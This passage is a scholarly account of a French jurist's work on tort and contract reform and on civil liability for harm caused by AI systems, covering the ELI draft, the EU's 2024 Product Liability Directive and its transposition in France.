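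The French rule does not bind people outside the contract. In the *Boot Shop* case of 2006, a company running a business in premises rented by someone else sued the landlords for neglecting the building. The full court of the Cour de cassation held that an outsider may base a tort claim on a breach of contract that caused it loss. This could leave the outsider better off than the tenant, because any cap on damages in the lease would bind only the tenant. In a 2010 article, Borghetti asked how to "break deadlock" on this question. When the full court confirmed the *Boot Shop* rule in January 2020, he titled his note on the decision "no mercy for debtors!".

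### From the Terré group to the 2017 bill

Borghetti also took part in reform work. His CV from Université Paris-Panthéon-Assas lists him as a member of the justice ministry's technical group on contract law in 2009–2010. From 2009 to 2013 he belonged to a group of scholars, led by François Terré at the Institut de France, that drafted a new law of obligations. He wrote the chapters on causation and on the main special torts for the group's 2011 volume on civil liability, and wrote about creditors' rights and about obligations that depend on a condition or a date for a 2013 volume.

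The Terré group had more success with contracts. Its draft dropped "cause", the old requirement that a contract have a sufficient legal reason, and allowed judges to intervene when unforeseen events make performance much more expensive. The government did both when it rewrote contract law by ordinance on 10 February 2016. But several European models and an earlier draft directed by Pierre Catala also influenced that reform.

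The group proposed limiting liability for things to cases of bodily injury. It also wanted tort rules to govern bodily injury even between parties to a contract, so that a passenger hurt on a train and a bystander hurt by the train would have the same kind of claim.

The justice ministry consulted the public on a preliminary draft from April to July 2016 and published its bill on 13 March 2017. The bill included the proposal on bodily injury, but it kept strict liability for things without limiting it to bodily injury, so Borghetti and the group lost on that point. The bill separated harm from loss, as he had advocated, and defined loss as injury to a "lawful interest". That phrase comes from the Catala draft, whose part on civil liability Viney had directed.

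The bill did not rank interests, but it favoured victims of bodily injury in several places. Parties could not exclude or limit liability for such injury by contract. If one of several people had caused the harm but nobody could tell which, the special rule on causation would help only victims of bodily injury.

Borghetti wrote two long commentaries on the 2016 draft, and in his article on the 2017 bill he called the bill "one more step" towards reform. He and Whittaker also translated the bill into English, using "harm" for *dommage*, "loss" for *préjudice*, and "civil liability" instead of "tort law".

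They were fairly critical of the bill. Infantino places their chapter, with one by the French contract scholar Yves-Marie Laithier, among those that stress the bill's inconsistencies. These include a clumsy merger of contract and tort rules, a vague idea of loss and a priority for bodily injury that the drafters never openly stated. Other contributors worried instead that writing judge-made rules into the Code would leave judges too little freedom.

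### The reform in 2026

The 2017 bill never became law. In July 2020 the senators Jacques Bigot and André Reichardt tried to revive part of it. In *Responsabilité civile*, Bigot and Reichardt (2020) noted that civil liability still rested on five articles almost unchanged since 1804, although two centuries of court decisions had transformed the law. The resulting Senate bill used the ministry's text but kept only what Parliament might pass quickly. It left out road accidents, defective products, environmental harm and civil penalties.

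It also restored the *non-cumul* rule for bodily injury, dropping one of the few Terré proposals that the government had accepted. The Senate's *23 propositions pour simplifier la vie des Français* (2020) recommended a compromise for outsiders to a contract. They would have to prove an independent ground of liability in tort, but could sue in contract if they had no other claim and had a legitimate interest in the contract's performance. Borghetti contributed a chapter on how defendants can escape liability to a 2021 book on the Senate bill.

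Since then, the law has changed piecemeal. The Sénat's report *Proposition de loi visant à adapter le droit de la responsabilité civile* concerned a single-article bill, which became law in April 2024 and added the judge-made rule on nuisance between neighbours to the Code. In July 2024 the commercial chamber of the Cour de cassation held that an outsider who relies on a breach of contract is bound by the contract's limits on liability. This ruling removed much of the advantage that *Boot Shop* had given outsiders.

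Houlié filed a new general bill on 15 September 2025 (Gazette du Palais, 2025). Borghetti and his colleague Maxime Cormier organised a conference on it that November, where Houlié was to present the text (Université Paris-Panthéon-Assas, *Réformer le régime de la responsabilité civile et améliorer l'indemnisation des victimes*, 2025). In his written question on the 2024 Directive that December, Houlié also asked whether the government would include the transposition, due by 9 December 2026, in the general reform, which he said had begun in 2017 but had never been carried out.

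In autumn 2026 the government was working on a much narrower bill, on damage done during demonstrations. According to Vie publique's *Projet de loi relatif à la réparation des dommages résultant de violences*, each member of a group that commits violence or damage would have to compensate the victims, and the state could in some cases seize the person's family and housing benefits. After violence around school blockades, ministers brought the Senate debate forward. Barbarit (2026) reported in *Nouvelle loi « casseurs-payeurs »* that even demonstrators who had broken nothing could have to pay.

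## Liability for damage caused by artificial intelligence

Borghetti's first paper on AI, about accidents, was for the Assas colloquium of April 2017 and is only six pages long in the published proceedings. His publication list has two longer papers on the subject from 2019, the book chapter "How can Artificial Intelligence be Defective?" and the article "Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence: What Should its Basis Be?", which appeared in a Sciences Po law journal and came out in Spanish in 2023.

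### The Commission's expert group

Between the colloquium and these two papers, Borghetti joined the European Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies. His 2023 CV from Paris-Panthéon-Assas University lists his membership as 2018 to 2021, while his profile on the university's website gives 2020 as the final year.

The group had two formations. According to the European Law Institute's *Wendehorst at the EC Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies* (2019), the Product Liability Formation advised on how the 1985 Directive applied to traditional products and new technologies, and the New Technologies Formation worked on principles for adapting European and national law.

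*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies' report on AI, came from the group's New Technologies Formation alone. Its annex lists sixteen members, of whom only Nathalie Devillier is from France. Borghetti is not among them, so the report's conclusions are not his. His absence suggests that he probably sat in the Product Liability Formation, which would also suit his specialism.

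Four of the sixteen members later worked with Borghetti at the ELI. The group recommended strict liability for anyone who operates a technology that puts others at increased risk, such as an AI-driven robot in a public space. It defined the operator as the person who benefits from the technology and controls its risk. The members thought that if a car's owner and the company that keeps updating its software both qualify, the one with more control should be liable. They also thought producers should be liable for defects that appear after the sale, as long as the producers still control the updates, and should not have a development risk defence. They saw no need to give AI systems legal personality, because existing people or organisations can be held liable for the harm.

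### When is an algorithm defective?

Suppose a fleet of self-driving cars causes 20 crashes with injuries over a distance in which human drivers would cause 100. In one of the 20, a car fails to recognise a cyclist at dusk and breaks her leg. To claim under product liability law, she has to show that the car was defective, so a court needs something to compare it with.

Comparing the car with its own design doesn't help her much. Every car in the fleet runs the same software, and unless a sensor was broken, the software worked as it always does. If the system learned from data, its developers never specified how it should respond to this cyclist.

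A human driver is a more promising comparison, since an attentive one would have seen the victim. But the court could also compare the whole fleet with human drivers, and then the car would pass easily. So would the cars in the other 19 crashes, and none of the victims would have a claim, however obvious the mistake that injured them. That seems hard to accept, and it does not seem necessary to protect a useful technology. If the manufacturer paid for all 20 crashes, and the injuries were of similar severity, it would pay about a fifth of what 100 crashes by human drivers would cost. Drivers' insurers pay these costs now, but the manufacturer could include them in the price of the car.

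The court might instead compare the car with a rival model that would have braked. But under both the 1985 and the 2024 Directives, a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies considered a related problem, the liability of a business that uses a machine where it would otherwise use an employee. It suggested comparing the machine with human performance until the technology outperforms people, and after that with comparable technology that the business could be expected to use.

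In *Product Liability for Defective AI* (2023), Buiten proposes that courts determine an acceptable failure rate for autonomous systems and apply a risk-utility test to their design. The court would weigh the design's risks against its benefits, usually by asking whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer. In 2021, Borghetti co-wrote a comparison of the role of such tests in thirteen European legal systems.

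The risk-utility approach is probably the most coherent of these, but it is expensive for the cyclist because she would need experts to examine the software and show that a better version was feasible. Borghetti's general objection that proving a design defect usually amounts to proving fault also applies to it.

Suing for fault directly is also difficult. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies thought operators should have to choose a suitable system, monitor it and maintain it. The car's owner may have done all of this, and the manufacturer may have tested the software for years. The cyclist could then lose the case even though everyone agrees that the car should have stopped.

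### The French road accident law

In France, a cyclist injured in an accident with a motor vehicle would not need to prove fault or a defect. The law of 5 July 1985, often called the Badinter law, gives her a claim against the driver or keeper of any motor vehicle involved, and compulsory insurance normally pays. In a 2018 article, Borghetti called this liability "extra-strict". Under the ordinary French rule on liability for things, a keeper can avoid liability by proving an unforeseeable and irresistible outside event. The 1985 law excludes that defence, as well as the defence that a third party caused the accident. Even the cyclist's own carelessness would not reduce her compensation for bodily injury, unless it was inexcusable and the sole cause of the accident.

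The fleet's safety record is therefore irrelevant to her claim. The defect matters only if the insurer later tries to recover its money from the manufacturer, and an insurer can afford software experts.

The 1985 law gives a passenger much the same rights as the cyclist, but it protects the driver less. A driver's own fault can reduce or exclude her compensation, and if she is hurt when her car leaves the road with no other vehicle involved, she normally has nobody to sue under that law. Somebody reading a newspaper while the software drives is hard to classify. If a court treats her as the driver, she may have to prove a defect to be compensated.

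The 1985 law may also do little to make the software safer. According to Borghetti, it did little to improve human driving, and manufacturers of self-driving cars would bear the cost of accidents only if insurers regularly claimed against them.

Borghetti's work on other subjects suggests that he might favour special regimes of this kind. He would give medicines their own rules, and he has argued that special laws made the general liability for things obsolete. On that reasoning, lawmakers would write rules for each type of accident, such as road or medical accidents, whether or not AI was involved. Such rules would work well for the cyclist, but they would not help a visitor whom an autonomous robot knocks down in a warehouse unless Parliament had also legislated for warehouse robots. Liability for things might help the visitor, although a court would have to decide who controls a machine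 that steers itself. If France abolished that rule, as Borghetti has suggested, the visitor could rely only on liability for fault or for defective products.

### The ELI draft

Borghetti's work at the ELI was more practical. In January 2022, *ELI Response to Public Consultation on Civil Liability*, by Bernhard Koch, Borghetti and five colleagues, answered the Commission's questions on adapting liability rules to AI. One of those colleagues, Christiane Wendehorst, had also written a tentative draft of a complete new directive. The group worked on her draft that spring, with Koch and Borghetti as reporters, and the ELI's council approved the result on 5 July.

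The European Law Institute's *ELI Draft of a Revised Product Liability Directive* (2022) covers both digital and physical products. The team discussed mentioning AI separately but decided this would add nothing, because the existing European definition of digital content already includes AI.

The draft is fairly strict about systems that learn. A product is defective if its design allows it to acquire dangerous properties later. A manufacturer could not argue that its car was safe when it left the factory and only learned afterwards to pass too close to cyclists. The producer is also liable for updates that it supplies or approves, and for failing to supply an update that safety law requires. An outsider who changes the software without the producer's consent is liable for the change, as the producer of a separate product.

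The victim still has the burden of proof, but it shifts to the defendant in two situations. One is when the law requires the product to record its own operation and the record is missing, or the company that controls the record refuses the victim reasonable access. The other is when the product breaks a safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered. The rule on records would help the cyclist a good deal, since only the car's data are likely to show what the software detected.

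The most original part of the draft is a separate chapter on companies that breach product safety law. The example given is an electric scooter recalled for faulty speed control. A shop that goes on selling it would be liable to a customer who is hurt because the scooter goes too fast. The shop would not be liable under this chapter if the battery caught fire, because the recall did not concern the battery. Companies could avoid liability by proving that an obstacle beyond their control prevented them from complying, so the rule is close to fault liability with the burden of proof reversed.

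The authors described this chapter as the "missing link" in the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, which sets safety requirements for AI systems but has no rules on compensating victims. The chapter covers purely financial loss if preventing that loss was a specific purpose of the duty the company breached. Borghetti had argued in 2008 for restricting compensation for such losses. The draft is compatible with that position because it allows only a narrow group of these claims, but it is more generous than one would expect from his ranking of interests.

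The draft is a joint text and clearly differs from Borghetti's views on some points. It keeps the development risk defence, though its authors express doubts about it, and it makes shops liable only as a last resort. In his own article on consumer protection the following year, Borghetti argued against both rules.

He was also the sole author of a 2023 chapter, "Adapting Product Liability to Digitalization: Trying Not to Put New Wine Into Old Wineskins", and a 2025 article on civil liability and AI. The chapter title's biblical image suggests some unease about stretching old rules to fit new products, which is more or less what the ELI draft does with the 1985 test of defect.

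### One directive or two

On 28 September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives. One became the 2024 Directive, and the other, the AI Liability Directive, dealt with fault-based claims under national law. It would have allowed courts to order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, a category in the AI Act that includes many systems used in recruitment and credit scoring. In some cases courts would also have presumed that the defendant's fault led to what the AI system did. The claimant would still have needed to establish the fault and show that the system's output caused the harm.

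Borghetti and Koch were again the reporters for the European Law Institute's reply, *European Commission's Proposal for a Revised Product Liability Directive* (2023). It welcomes the product liability draft but questions the need for a second directive. It asks why there should be "an extremely complex set of provisions specifically for AI" while victims of other technology, perhaps just as opaque, get no help. The reply prefers to add the institute's chapter on breaches of safety law to the product liability directive, where it would apply to every technology.

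They illustrate it with an AI system for credit scoring. After some time on the market, the system is found to reject an unusual number of creditworthy customers, and 30% of the bank employees who should be supervising it don't understand its limitations. If the producer takes no corrective action, a customer wrongly refused a loan could claim compensation from the producer, provided she can prove causation.

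The argument for treating all technologies alike is persuasive on questions of proof, since a patient harmed by a complicated drug may find it as hard to show what went wrong as a cyclist hit by a self-driving car. But AI systems also keep changing after they are sold and act without direct human control, and these features may make a special rule easier to justify.

The 2024 Directive adopts much of what the ELI wanted on digital products, but not the chapter on breaches of safety law:

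| Subject | ELI proposals | 2024 Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Digital content and digital services, including AI and software used online by subscription | Software, including AI systems, however the customer gets access to it; free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt |
| Learning after sale | A design that lets the product become dangerous is a defect | The ability to learn is one circumstance in judging safety |
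| Updates | The producer answers for approved updates and for missing ones that safety law requires | The manufacturer answers for updates within its control and for missing ones needed for safety |
| Disclosure of evidence | Available before a lawsuit as well as during it | Available during a lawsuit; national rules on earlier disclosure still apply |
| Leaked data | Victims can claim | No claim for the leak itself |
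| Purely financial loss | Victims can claim for some breaches of safety law | No claim |

The rules on proof also moved closer to what the European Law Institute (ELI) had asked for. Under the Commission's draft, a claimant facing excessive difficulties had to show that a defect was likely "on the basis of sufficiently relevant evidence". The ELI objected that this phrase seemed to require more than a 51% probability, which should be enough if likelihood is the standard. The final text drops the phrase but keeps the condition of "excessive difficulties", which the ELI had also criticised as unclear. The recitals explain, however, that a claimant need not describe an AI system's specific characteristics to meet it. Courts must also presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm,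 or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. A car that swerves into a wall on an empty road clearly meets this last condition, but the parties would probably dispute whether the car that failed to detect the cyclist at dusk does.

### Transposition in France

To transpose the 2024 Directive by 9 December 2026, France has to revise the Civil Code's articles on defective products, which do not mention software.

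France also has a choice to make about the development risk defence, which producers there currently can't use for products derived from the human body. The European Law Institute warned that the Commission's draft would force France to give up this exception, but the final text again allows member states to have exceptions under certain conditions.

If France is late in transposing the directive, victims will still have some of its protection. A directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company, but judges must interpret national law in line with it as far as the wording allows. The Civil Code defines a product as any movable item, and French law treats intangible property as movable, so a court could probably include software. French judges can already infer a defect from circumstantial evidence, as the hepatitis B litigation showed. But they cannot create new defendants, so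 until Parliament adopts the new rule, someone injured by a device from a Chinese seller could not use it to sue the company that stored and dispatched the device.

### A single operator for high-risk systems

In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each country's own law therefore still governs fault claims over AI. The customer who was wrongly refused a loan would have a reasonable case in France if she could prove fault and causation, but in England she would face the same obstacle as the bakery with the cut cable. The ELI's chapter on safety law would have reduced that difference.

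The European Parliament's study *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (July 2025) instead proposes making a single operator strictly liable for the harm that a high-risk AI system causes. The victim could sue that operator without proving fault or a defect, and the operator could then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The law firm DDG's *Legal Analysis of the Study "Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability"* (2025) describes the proposal as an autonomous, strict and harmonised regime.

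The proposal has much in common with the French road accident law and with Borghetti's argument that victims should always be able to sue the shop, since in each case the victim has a defendant who is easy to find. It is also simpler than the approach in the 2019 expert report, under which the victim might have to find out whether the car's owner or the software company had more control.

However, the ELI's objection to special rules for AI has some force against the proposal. Two patients might suffer the same injury from equally complicated machines, but only the one whose machine contained high-risk AI would be spared from proving a defect. Supporters could reply that this is no reason to leave both without help, and that France passed a law on road accidents without waiting for a general theory of accidents.

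The road accident law also depends on compulsory insurance, and a single-operator rule would probably need it too. If a hospital were the operator of a diagnostic system, it would have to pay for errors in software it can't inspect, and then claim against a developer whose contract may limit what the hospital can recover.
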